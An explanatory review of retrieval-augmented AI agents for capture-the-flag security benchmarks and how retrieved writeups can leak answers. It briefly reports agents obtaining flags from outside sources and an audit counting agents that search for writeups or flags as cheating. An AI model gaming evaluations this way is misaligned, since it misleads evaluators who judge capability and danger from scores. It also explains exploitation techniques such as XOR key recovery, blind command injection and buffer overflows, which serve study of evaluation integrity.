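# Retrieval-augmented AI agents for security tasks and the leakage of benchmark answers through retrieval

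## Security agents, the challenges they are tested on, and retrieval

A security agent is an AI system that looks for weaknesses in software and tries to exploit them. It uses a language model to issue commands through tools such as a command line, read the results and choose the next command. Developers often test these agents on puzzles from hacking competitions, and AI companies and governments use the scores to help judge how dangerous a model might be. Many agents can also look things up in a stored collection of documents or on the open web. The puzzles come from past competitions and their solutions are public, so an agent may find the solution to the puzzle it is being tested on. It then earns full marks without showing that it could solve the puzzle itself.

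### Challenges, flags and writeups

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle that a player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag, from a vulnerable program or file. Hackers have competed at such puzzles since the DEFCON conference of 1993. In the "jeopardy" format, each puzzle is solved separately for a set number of points. In attack-and-defence contests, teams guard their own servers while breaking into other teams' servers. Most research on agents uses the jeopardy format, but *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) also tests AI in attack-and-defence contests.

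In an invented example, the organisers hand out a small encrypted file and mention that every flag begins with the characters "flag{". The file was encrypted by combining each byte of the text with the same one-byte key, using exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The file begins with the bytes 36, 46, 35, 37, 57. The player knows that the first letter must be "f", which computers store as 102, and 36 XOR 102 gives 66. If 66 is the key, the second byte should decrypt to "l", and 46 XOR 66 is indeed 108, the code for "l". Applying 66 to the rest of the file produces flag{short_keys_leak}, which the player pastes into the scoreboard.

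A writeup is a published account of how somebody solved a challenge. A writeup of this one would include a technique that works on any puzzle of the kind, which is to use a known first letter to find a one-byte key. It would also include the number 66 and the flag, which are useless on other puzzles, although the flag alone is enough to solve this one. Researchers disagree about which of these an agent may read and still have its result count.

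*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) sorts 200 real challenges into six categories. The XOR puzzle would fall under cryptography (52 challenges), where players break ciphers that were badly chosen or badly used. Reverse engineering (51) means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In binary exploitation, or "pwn" (39), the player takes control of a running program by giving it input it handles badly, such as more text than it has set aside memory for. Web challenges (19) put the flag behind a flawed website, and forensics challenges (15) hide it in a damaged file or a recording of network traffic. The miscellaneous category (24) covers everything else, including phone apps.

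Flags make the challenges easy to grade. A program compares the submitted string with the stored one, so no human has to judge the quality of the hack. In the version of the Cybench benchmark that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used, the program does a case-insensitive search for the reference flag in the agent's answer and allows three submissions. Exact matching also keeps made-up flags, which are common, from being counted as correct. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source frameworks for automated hacking and found that eight produced a made-up flag on at least one challenge.

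The check cannot distinguish a flag obtained by breaking the program from one copied off a web page. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of how such tests work, notes that most of them grade the outcome and ignore the method, because there are too many legitimate ways to attack a system. *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025) counts a task as solved if the correct flag appears anywhere in the agent's conversation, even if the agent never submits it. This rule is reasonable because agents sometimes find a flag but run out of turns before submitting it, and flags are unusual enough strings that one rarely appears by accident. But an agent that merely opens a writeup containing the flag would also satisfy the rule.

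Competitions exist largely to teach, so players publish writeups of their solutions once an event ends and secrecy is no longer needed to protect the ranking. The site CTFtime collects these writeups. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, gathered more than 10,000 of them from the site, covering some 700 large competitions over five years. Some organisers also publish writeups. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, thank four organisers for releasing their challenges "along with detailed writeups and rich metadata".

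There would be hardly any benchmarks without that openness, because benchmark builders need the original files and some proof that each task can be solved. The builders then add their own copies of the answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task to check that the task still works. In NYU CTF Bench, each challenge comes with a metadata file that includes the true flag. The testing software hides the flag from the model, but the dataset is public.

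### The agent loop

Zhang and colleagues write the loop down as three operations, which repeat at each time step t:

rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ)

sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Here m is the agent's memory, in practice the text of the model's prompt. The model reads m and writes a response r containing an action a, normally one shell command. The surrounding software runs the command in the environment s, an isolated Linux machine, and returns the command's output as an observation o. The response and observation go into memory, and the next step begins. On the XOR puzzle, an agent might list the files in the first step, print the bytes in the second, and in the third run a short Python script that tries all 256 possible keys. It would then submit its answer.

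The Cybench agent kept its instructions and last three exchanges in memory and had 15 steps to finish a task. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used the popular ReAct pattern, in which the model writes out a thought before each action, and allowed the agent up to 30 turns. More elaborate designs split the work among several agents, but Peng and colleagues found that single agents did about as well on easy and medium tasks.

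The important variable for leaked answers is o. Output from the target program, a page from a search engine and a passage from a document store all enter memory as text, and the model conditions its next action on all of them in the same way. Giving an agent access to outside knowledge therefore only requires adding a tool to the loop or a block of text to the prompt.

### Retrieval

Giving an agent a retrieval tool is reasonable because new vulnerabilities keep appearing after a model's training data ends, and because models have trouble using what they do know. Ji and colleagues tested five models on CTF techniques and found that they did well when the right technique was among the listed options, but poorly when they had to come up with it for a given situation.

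The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches an external store of text, called a knowledge base, and adds the best matches to the model's input before the model answers. CTFAgent (Ji and colleagues) and CRAKEN both search knowledge bases drawn from CTF writeups.

Plain RAG has three steps. The first happens once, in advance: a program splits the documents into chunks and passes each through an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. In the second step the program embeds the query in the same way and ranks the chunks by how closely their direction matches. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between query vector q and document vector d:

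cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, so that length doesn't affect the result. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the third step, the program pastes the few highest-scoring chunks into the prompt.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three will do to show the arithmetic. Say the query "recover the key of an XOR-encrypted file" becomes q = (2, 1, 0), and the knowledge base holds three chunks:

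| Chunk | Vector d | q · d | ‖q‖ ‖d‖ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking XOR ciphers | (3, 1, 0) | 7 | √5 × √10 ≈ 7.07 | 0.99 |
| Recovering deleted files | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | √5 × √5 = 5 | 0.80 |
| Attacking a website's database | (0, 1, 2) | 1 | √5 × √5 = 5 | 0.20 |

A system that keeps the top two would add the first and second chunks to the prompt and leave out the third.

The formula scores text only on similarity. The text most similar to a challenge's description is very often a writeup of that challenge, since many writeups open by repeating the description. (Ji and colleagues, choosing writeups for their quiz, kept only those with a "Challenge Description" section.) So if the knowledge base contains the solution to a test task, a well-built retriever will tend to rank it first, even if nobody intended this.

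### The benchmarks and where they stand

Security agents are often tested on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. *InterCode* (2023) introduced the oldest of these, InterCode-CTF, which has 100 tasks from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's practice platform for high-school students. NYU CTF Bench is harder, with 200 tasks from the student-run CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and it grades each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

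*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 real vulnerabilities in web applications, all rated critical and all published in a six-week window in 2024. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws.) The agent attacks a live copy of the application and succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as crashing the site, reading a secret database table or logging in as administrator. In the "zero-day" setting it gets no information about the flaw, and in the "one-day" setting it gets the official short description. The tasks have no single flag to copy, but a working exploit can leak. Exploits for some of the flaws were already public, and Zhu and colleagues drew on those they could find when building their own reference solutions.

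Scores on all four have risen a lot. By December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues had solved 81 of 85 usable tasks on InterCode-CTF, allowing five attempts at each. The best model in the original Cybench paper solved 17.5% of tasks, and *CT0* (2026) reports that Cybench scores rose from under 20% to above 80% in two years. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model solved all 35 Cybench tasks it was given on the first attempt. By then, according to aiworld.eu, Anthropic had called the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

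Agents have more room to improve on NYU CTF Bench. GPT-4 solved 5% of it in 2024. In May 2026, *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) reached 54.7% with the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5, and the strongest closed models would probably do better. The *NYU CTF Bench* page in AIMS, a Stanford measurement database, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

Progress on CVE-Bench is harder to judge. The best agents scored 13% at its launch in March 2025, and Fan and colleagues list a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. But the 90% comes from 34 of the 40 tasks in the benchmark's first version, whose grader auditors had found too generous. It could count a database attack as successful because a telltale command appeared in the logs, whether or not the database had executed it. Fan and colleagues' best result on the repaired version was 45%, with an open model in the one-day setting,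 so the 90% and 45% scores are hardly comparable.

The tasks an agent faces can differ between evaluations that use the same benchmark. Cybench has 40 tasks, but the most common implementation has 39 because it leaves one out over licensing, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). *CAIBench* uses 38 and *CT0* counts 33. Fan and colleagues could get only 192 of the 200 NYU tasks to start.

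AI companies now put more weight on harder tests. In reporting on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic highlights ExploitBench, ExploitGym and others built from real software flaws. The 2025 retrieval experiments on CTFAgent and CRAKEN used the older benchmarks and models that solved far fewer tasks than current ones. Their scores are useful for estimating the size of retrieval's effect, but not for judging what agents can do today.

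### Two kinds of contamination

Training contamination means that the model's training data included the benchmark tasks or their answers. Evaluation-time contamination means that the agent obtains the answers during testing, from any source outside the model.

Early results hinted at training contamination. In Shao and colleagues' experiments for NYU CTF Bench, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 CSAW finals, above the human median of 1,321, but zero in both 2023 rounds. Zhang and colleagues point to this drop because the 2023 tasks came out after the model's training data ended. The evidence is thin because GPT-4 showed the reverse pattern in the same table, with 300 points in the 2023 qualifying round and none in 2022, and because all these scores differ by only a handful of solved challenges.

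Turtayev and colleagues saw an agent working on one InterCode-CTF task fetch data from a web address that belonged to another task in the set and return that task's flag. To test how much the models had memorised, they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which may just mean that the tasks were easy. The team concluded that the training data probably contained part of the benchmark, but could not prove it.

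The standard defence against contamination is to use tasks newer than the model. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the company worried about contamination and built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks date from after December 2023, the training cutoff for all but one of the models first tested on it.

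New tasks do nothing against evaluation-time contamination, and the reason is a matter of dates. For a solution to contaminate training, someone must have published it before the model's training cutoff. For it to contaminate a test, someone need only have published it before the test took place, which is always later and can be years later. A task newer than the model is safe from the first and not from the second. Cybench shows the gap. In some of Zhang and colleagues' runs the agents had web search, and by then the organisers' writeups were online, so for those runs the cutoff argument settles nothing. (Search made little difference in the event: with three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task with it than without, and GPT-4o one fewer.)

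Knowledge-base leakage can happen only if a solution was public before the fixed knowledge base was assembled. Search-time contamination happens through live web search or downloads, so even a writeup published on the morning of the test can leak.

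## How agents use a knowledge base of past solutions

CRAKEN stores whole writeups and has a language model compose a new hint from them each time the agent starts a task. CTFAgent instead condenses each writeup in advance into one or two short lessons and pastes the closest lessons into the prompt unchanged.

### How CRAKEN writes a hint

Shao and colleagues built CRAKEN on D-CIPHER, an earlier agent by many of the same researchers that has no knowledge base. D-CIPHER imitates a human CTF team by dividing the work among three agents. The auto-prompter writes the planner's opening prompt. The planner looks over the challenge, writes a step-by-step plan and delegates one step at a time to the executor, which has a fuller set of tools. The executor works only on that step and sends back a summary, and the planner may then change the plan. Only the planner can submit a flag. This split keeps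 each agent's memory short, because the planner reads summaries instead of the raw output of every command.

CRAKEN's retrieval starts when the planner delegates a step. A language model reads the description of the step and extracts the objective, a search query and three to five keywords. The query then goes through a loop:

1. A retriever fetches the closest documents from the store.
2. A relevance grader answers yes or no to whether the documents bear on the query. After a no, a rewriter rephrases the query and the search starts again.
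3. A generator writes a hint based on the documents.
4. A hallucination grader checks whether the documents support the hint. If they don't, the system throws the hint away and tries again.
5. An answer grader checks whether the hint answers the query. After a yes, the hint goes into the executor's prompt. After a no, the rewriter rephrases the query and the search starts again.

If the loop reaches its limit without a hint that passes, it returns nothing and the executor works unaided. (In the published pseudocode the counter goes up only when a hint fails the last check, so a query that kept finding irrelevant documents would run forever. This is probably a slip in the write-up.)

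The graders are ordinary language-model calls, by default to the same model that runs the agent, each with a prompt a few sentences long. Only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the relevance check, even though its prompt includes the words "does not need to be a stringent test". This low rate suggests that the knowledge base often held nothing close to the task. Of the hints the generator then wrote, 72.7% failed the hallucination check, and 95.2% of the rest passed the final check. If those rates are independent, one trip through the loop produces a usable hint about 11% of the time (0.438 × 0.273 × 0.952), so CRAKEN depends heavily on retries.

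None of the graders has access to the target program. They can check that a hint is faithful to a writeup and answers the query, but a faithful hint about the wrong vulnerability passes both checks.

CRAKEN also has a graph-based variant, in which software turns the writeups into (entity, relation, entity) triplets ahead of time and links them into a network. For example, with the hypothetical triplets (RC4, is a, stream cipher) and (stream cipher, fails under, keystream reuse), a search that starts at RC4 can reach keystream reuse even if no single writeup mentions both. The system finds the part of the network that matches the query, adds passages from the ordinary vector search, and sends everything through the same graders.

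### The three stores and the CSAW rule

Shao and colleagues built three stores from material on GitHub and Hugging Face to find out what kind of knowledge helps agents. The first has 1,298 CTF writeups. The second has 135 payloads, which are compact exploit scripts labelled with the vulnerability they attack. The third has 4,656 code snippets, each a programming task with its solution, which they used to test whether better coding alone would make an agent better at hacking.

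All 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench come from CSAW competitions, so the team left every CSAW writeup out of the store. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to match 1,298 writeups against 200 tasks. It is also conservative, since it removes even writeups of CSAW challenges that the benchmark doesn't use, but little is lost because other competitions teach the same techniques. If the rule caught every copy, any gain from the writeups must come from what people wrote about other challenges.

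### What the hints added

The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the experiment.

| System | Tasks solved (of 200) | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| D-CIPHER, no retrieval | 38 | 19.0% |
| CRAKEN, writeups | 42 | 21.0% |
| CRAKEN, writeups with graph retrieval | 44 | 22.0% |
| CRAKEN, code snippets | 35 | 17.5% |
| CRAKEN, payloads | 32 | 16.0% |
| CRAKEN, all three stores | 31 | 15.5% |

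Writeups improved results slightly, and everything else made them worse. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that step-by-step accounts of real attacks guide agents better than bare code, which is plausible. The combined store may also have done poorly because it contains more than three times as many code snippets as writeups, and every snippet among the top matches takes a place that a writeup could have had.

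These differences are small, though. According to the paper's list of solved challenges, CRAKEN solved nine that D-CIPHER did not, and D-CIPHER solved five that CRAKEN did not, for a net gain of four. If retrieval made no difference and a coin toss settled each of those 14, a split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur about 42% of the time. The version with graph retrieval solved two more tasks than the default version overall, with five more outside reverse engineering and three fewer within it.

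A gain of four tasks is within the variation agents show from run to run. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that repeated an identical attack 100 times per agent and found success rates between 25% and 85%, depending on the model. An agent with a success rate in that range can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, and the survey concludes that comparisons based on single runs are unreliable. Four leaked solutions would also be enough to produce a gain of four tasks.

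Results from the other models further weaken the case for retrieval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 17.5% to 18.5% with writeups and GPT-4o from 10.5% to 11.5%, but GPT-4.1 fell from 13.5% to 11.5% and DeepSeek V3 from 3.0% to 2.0%. Across all five models, D-CIPHER solved 127 tasks in 1,000 attempts and CRAKEN solved 129. Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, but GPT-4.1 doesn't fit that pattern, since it beat GPT-4o without retrieval and solved fewer tasks with it.

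With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the solve rate was 21.0% when the hints went to the executors and 17.0% when they went to the planner. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that planning draws mostly on the model's general ability, while carrying out a step needs specific facts that fit what the agent has just observed. When the smaller Claude Haiku handled the retrieval for a Sonnet agent, the rate dropped to 19.0%, the same as with no retrieval, so writing a good hint evidently takes a capable model. Adding hints also raised the average cost per solved task, from $0.52 for D-CIPHER to $0.68 for CRAKEN.

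### An attack borrowed from other ciphers

One challenge from the 2019 CSAW finals shows how a writeup about a different puzzle can help. Players had to recover a flag encrypted with a broken version of RC4 written in Rust.

RC4 is a stream cipher. It stretches a key into a long run of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and XORs the keystream with the message. A program must never use the same stretch of keystream twice. Suppose it encrypts two messages p₁ and p₂ with the same keystream k:

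c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k

An eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted messages gets

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

because k cancels out. If the eavesdropper knows or can guess p₁, then p₂ follows immediately. A program that repeats a short keystream within a single message makes the same mistake, and a few known characters then expose the rest, much as the known first letter of a flag exposes a one-byte XOR key.

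CRAKEN's query was about weaknesses in how RC4 programs in Rust track their internal state and handle input, and it did not name the challenge or the competition. The returned hint drew on four challenges from other events. A Google CTF challenge used the AES cipher with a fixed starting value, so every message got the same keystream. A WhiteHat contest challenge used the A5/1 cipher and refreshed its input only every 30 seconds. In the third challenge, the keystream repeated after 16 bytes. The fourth contained a version of RC4 with a plus sign changed to a minus.

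Three of the four involve the same mistake with different ciphers, and the hint explicitly stated that the lesson also applies to RC4. The hint also included general remarks about Rust and a list of recommendations for defenders, which are no use to a player. CRAKEN with Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed only one round of retrieval to solve the challenge. No other agent in the comparison solved it, including D-CIPHER with the same model.

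A single success could be luck, but the agent used the knowledge base as its designers intended. It got an idea from the knowledge base and still had to find the fault in this program and write the attack.

### How CTFAgent condenses writeups

GPT-4o's score on a quiz by Ji and colleagues fell from 88% to 51% when they removed the answer options, and they designed CTFAgent to address this weakness. A retrieval system might therefore help the model a lot just by naming the right technique.

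The team built the store by having GPT-4 extract up to two lessons from each of 1,084 writeups. Every lesson has a scenario (when the technique applies), an exploit method (how it works) and, where possible, an example payload. One lesson covers blind command injection, in which a player can make a server run commands but learns only whether each command succeeded. The player therefore uses commands whose success or failure answers a yes-or-no question. The example payload lists the files in a folder, keeps the names that begin with "f", counts them, and succeeds only if the count contains a 1. By asking enough of these questions, a player can work out file names and even file contents.

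The team instructed GPT-4 to write lessons that would apply to similar challenges anywhere. A second model, from DeepSeek, then scored each lesson against its writeup on a scale of one to five, and the team kept only the roughly 2,000 lessons that scored five. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 323 and found slight inaccuracies in two. A lesson contains far less of the original challenge than a full writeup does, although its example payload may be the one that solved the challenge.

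CTFAgent searches the store in two ways. The first search runs before the agent has identified a possible flaw, such as a buffer overflow, so it uses the program's code as the query and compares it with snippets of vulnerable code, each linked to a lesson. Another model had extracted these snippets from the writeups, or made up a plausible one where the writeup had no code. The system returns the two closest lessons along with the code itself. Once the agent has proposed a way to exploit the program, the second search uses that proposal as the query and compares it with the text of the lessons. Both searches run automatically, without the agent requesting them.

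Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a CSAW challenge called "puffin". The program sets aside 32 bytes of memory for the player's input but accepts up to 47 characters. It prints the flag if a nearby variable, initially zero, has any other value. When the agent decompiles the program, the first search matches its code to a lesson on buffer overflows, in which input exceeds its allotted space and overwrites the memory after it. The agent proposes an overflow, the second search returns a lesson with an example payload, and the agent adapts the payload and gets the flag. The example is weak evidence that retrieval was needed, because D-CIPHER solved "puffin" with no knowledge base.

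### What CTFAgent's retrieval was worth

CTFAgent also has better tools than the agents that came with the benchmarks. It can interact live with a remote server, it uses a stronger decompiler, and it gets tips when it misuses a command. To separate the effects, Ji and colleagues ran an ablation, removing first the retrieval and then the tools. Every version used GPT-4 Turbo and had one attempt of up to 30 rounds per task.

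| Version | InterCode-CTF (of 100) | NYU CTF Bench (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CTFAgent | 73 | 18 |
| Without retrieval | 59 | 13 |
| Without the improved tools | 61 | 8 |
| Benchmark's original agent | 39 | 8 |

(The paper prints 7.5% for the 13 NYU tasks. Thirteen out of 200 is 6.5%, and the counts for the individual categories do add up to 13.)

On InterCode-CTF, the 14 extra solves were in reverse engineering (six), cryptography (five) and forensics (three). With retrieval, the agent identified the right vulnerability in 82 tasks but failed to get the flag in 9 of them. Without it, the agent identified the right vulnerability in 76 tasks and failed to get the flag in 17 of them. So roughly six of the extra solves come from identifying more vulnerabilities, and eight from turning an identified vulnerability into a working attack more often. On the harder NYU tasks, the tools mattered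 more than the lessons.

CTFAgent's gain of 14 points is much larger than CRAKEN's gain of two. InterCode-CTF is an easier benchmark, where an agent may need only a reminder of a standard technique, and GPT-4 Turbo was a weaker model with more room to improve. CTFAgent also supplies short lessons without the agent having to request them. Overlap between the knowledge base and the test tasks is another possible cause, since none of the three criteria Ji and colleagues used to choose writeups excludes the competitions they tested on.

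On picoCTF 2024, a contest with 46 challenges and nearly 7,000 participating teams, CTFAgent solved 19 challenges for 1,875 points, which put it in the top 23.6%. The original NYU agent solved 12 and came in the top 47.2%. The contest took place after the release of the GPT-4 Turbo version used in the test, so the model can't have memorised the tasks. But the test included no version of CTFAgent without retrieval, so the result reflects the whole system and doesn't show how much the lessons contributed. The competition was also fairly easy, as picoCTF is aimed at high-school students.

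### Where retrieval helps and where it misleads

CTFAgent's results suggest that past solutions are most useful when the agent has roughly identified the vulnerability but needs the exact input to exploit it. Peng and colleagues saw the same problem when they tested automated hacking frameworks. On a task with a publicly known vulnerability, about 57% of runs identified the right CVE entry but failed to build a working exploit. The CTFSOLVER framework did better because its knowledge base contained a tested exploit for that vulnerability, and it automatically runs its stored exploits against every page it discovers. Removing the knowledge base lowered CTFSOLVER's total score from 88 points to 84, and this task accounts for the entire drop.

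The same study has the broadest evidence that retrieval can hurt performance. Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six frameworks and reran them on 22 challenges from the XBOW set, which security companies had written to order. They chose that set to limit contamination. Four of the six scored higher without their knowledge base: Cruiser rose from 42 points to 57, LuaN1ao from 83 to 90, CyberStrike from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest from 48 to 49. Besides CTFSOLVER, only XBow-Comp did worse, dropping from 77 to 71. A few points either way could be noise, as Peng and colleagues suspect for the smaller gains, but Cruiser's 15-point gain is harder to explain that way.

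The logs show that Cruiser often never got past the login page, so its failures had little to do with difficult hacking. Its knowledge base included examples of common passwords, and it kept trying similar ones. Without the examples, it experimented and found the right username and password.

Other agents lost time in a similar way. On one challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp both retrieved advice about forging login tokens, but the attack had to go through data submitted in a form. Both eventually abandoned the approach, XBow-Comp only after a long detour. On another challenge, the knowledge base covered the right type of vulnerability but not the obscure variant the task required. The agent tried what it found, failed, and wrongly concluded that the vulnerability was of another type. Irrelevant advice might have done less damage, because its failure would not have made the correct type look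 wrong.

Similarity search can retrieve an exploit for the wrong version of a program. Two versions of the same server software may differ by one digit in their version numbers, so their descriptions get almost identical vectors, yet an exploit for one may not work against the other. Some frameworks avoid this by looking up the software's exact name and version, but then a slightly different spelling returns no results.

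Many agents hardly used their knowledge bases. In frameworks where the model has to call a search tool, it rarely did. LuaN1ao completed a search in only half of its 44 runs, and Cruiser in nine. Agents also didn't always use what they retrieved. XBow-Comp once retrieved two kinds of relevant advice in a row, tried the first, failed, and switched to a different type of vulnerability without trying the second. CRAKEN and CTFAgent insert hints automatically, so the model doesn't need to call a search tool, but the agent then gets the bad hints too. Ji and colleagues report that inaccurate retrieval sometimes misled CTFAgent, and they propose a larger and cleaner store to address this.

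Most of the stores Peng and colleagues tested consist of payloads, the kind of material that also lowered CRAKEN's score. Their results therefore provide little evidence about stores of well-chosen writeups, and they contradict CTFAgent's results less sharply than they seem to.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

Newer systems also store what the agent learned from its own earlier work. This avoids the need for good writeups, which are scarce, but a lesson from one target may not apply to the next. Fan and colleagues tested ACE, a general method in which the model writes a playbook of advice and refines it as it works through many tasks. On NYU CTF Bench, with four attempts per task, the shared playbook raised DeepSeek-V3.1's solve rate from 19.4% to 24.5% but lowered Kimi-K2.5's from 38.6% to 34.4%. Of the other two models, one improved by 2.5 points and the other declined by about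 the same amount.

Fan and colleagues think the problem is that security targets have too little in common. They gave Kimi-K2.5 a separate playbook for each target, which the model improved over 16 attempts at that target. It solved 43.2% of the NYU tasks this way, compared with 39.6% in 16 attempts without a playbook. On AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing scenarios, it solved 54.5% with playbooks and 60.6% without them. Even notes about the same target don't reliably help, perhaps because a wrong early diagnosis stays in the notes and influences every later attempt.

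He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, report better results with a more structured memory. Their system is a team of agents that looks for vulnerabilities in source code and then tries to exploit them. After each task, a language model goes through the plans, commands and results and writes lessons at three levels:

- Vulnerability patterns record how a flaw showed itself, what test confirmed it, and which false leads came up along the way.
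- Strategies are general advice about the order of work, such as checking a program's configuration before writing an attack.
- Technical actions are commands and scripts that worked, along with mistakes and their corrections.

The memory is separated because an agent reading code needs to recognise a pattern, while an agent whose script has just crashed needs the right command. The memory stores failures as well as successes. Most writeups leave out failures because their authors tend to describe the route that worked. When an agent needs help, an embedding search returns the three closest items.

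With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the complete system solved 59.1% of Cybench tasks, and 50.0% without its memory of past solutions. Removing the memory also lowered the exploit success rate on BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay hackers to find them, from 60.0% to 40.0%. On CyberGym, where the agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities in large programs, the success rate fell from 31.5% to 22.6%. The system also consults general reference documents on common types of vulnerability. Removing those lowered the scores much less, by 3.9 points on Cybench, 7.5 on BountyBench exploits and 1.3 on CyberGym. The memory's larger effect is what one would expect if applying a technique is harder than knowing about it.

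He and colleagues also studied the effect of letting the memory grow. They ran the CyberGym tasks one after another in four conditions: no memory, a fixed memory of items that people had prepared, an empty memory that the agent filled as it went, and a prepared memory that continued to grow. Early on, the systems with prepared items did better. Later, the systems with a fixed memory or none levelled off while both systems with growing memories kept improving, and the one that began empty gradually caught up with those that began with prepared items. The prepared memory that continued to grow did best overall.

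With a memory like this, an agent's result on one task depends on the tasks it attempted before. Two teams could run the same agent on the same benchmark and get different scores because they ran the tasks in different orders. If a team ran the benchmark twice without clearing the memory, the agent would have its own notes on every task during the second run.

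## When retrieved help invalidates a test

An agent that rereads its own notes on a benchmark it has already attempted clearly has an unfair advantage. It is less clear whether reading a good tutorial is unfair, because looking things up is part of real security work. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) points out that CTF players usually start by searching the web for relevant techniques and similar cases, and that nobody considers this cheating. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell which documents invalidate a result.

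### Four definitions

Han, Mankikar and colleagues, writing for the AI company Scale AI in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), judge a document by its origin. A search contaminates the test if it returns clues to the answer that come from the evaluation set itself. They studied quiz benchmarks, where the typical leak is a copy of the dataset uploaded to a public site. They argue that such benchmarks were never meant to test search, since the questions are supposed to require reasoning and the score does not reflect how well an agent finds information.

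The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information beyond what the evaluators intended and beyond what would be available in the setting the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up the fix in next year's version of the software, so an agent tested on an old bug shouldn't be able to either. CAISI's *Background* adds that contamination depends on the evaluator's intent, so a result can be invalid even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't realise it was taking a shortcut.

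Lee and colleagues define cheating as relying on earlier writeups instead of solving the task directly, because a writeup usually explains the key steps.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count access to information as contamination only if it lets the system score without using the ability that the score is supposed to demonstrate. The same document can therefore be acceptable in one test and not in another.

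### Six documents an agent might retrieve

An agent working on the XOR puzzle described earlier, a file encrypted with the one-byte key 66, might retrieve a general tutorial on XOR ciphers or a writeup of another puzzle that uses the same technique. It might find a near-copy from a previous contest, with the same program and key but a different flag. It might also find a writeup of the puzzle itself with the flag blacked out, or the flag in a public copy of the benchmark. The last case in the table comes from tests on real software, where the agent might download a public exploit for a known vulnerability.

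None of the four papers discusses all six cases, so some entries are inferences from their wording. The last column applies when the claim being tested is that the agent can solve puzzles nobody has explained to it.

| Retrieved document | Han and colleagues | CAISI | Lee and colleagues | Angulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tutorial | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writeup of another challenge, same technique | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
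| Writeup of a near-copy | Unclear | Probably allowed | Unclear | Invalid |
| Writeup of the test challenge, no flag | Depends on the reading | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The flag, from a copy of the benchmark | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Public exploit for a known vulnerability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on the claim |

The cases at the top of the table are easy to judge, and so is retrieving the flag itself. CRAKEN's hint about RC4, which drew on writeups of other ciphers, belongs in the second row, and all four definitions permit it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) drew a similar line when they audited agents on Cybench. They counted searching for writeups, solutions or flags as cheating, but not researching a technique or reading documentation.

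A writeup of a nearly identical challenge from an older contest is harder to classify, because it gives the agent the key without the agent having to work it out. A human competitor could have found the writeup during the contest, so CAISI's realistic setting seems to include it. Lee and colleagues' definition may not cover it, because it isn't a writeup of the test challenge itself. Han and colleagues include near-duplicates of a test question when they describe the problem, but their formal definition covers only text derived from the evaluation set, which excludes the older writeup.

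Judging retrieved material by its origin causes problems even with ordinary writeups. Many writeups of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench are older than the benchmark, so they derive from the original contest rather than the evaluation set, and a strict reading of the definition would allow them. A looser reading would exclude anything derived from the underlying challenge, including those writeups, but it would also exclude every public exploit for a flaw in CVE-Bench. The definition works best for questions written specially for a benchmark, which are mostly what Han and colleagues had in mind.

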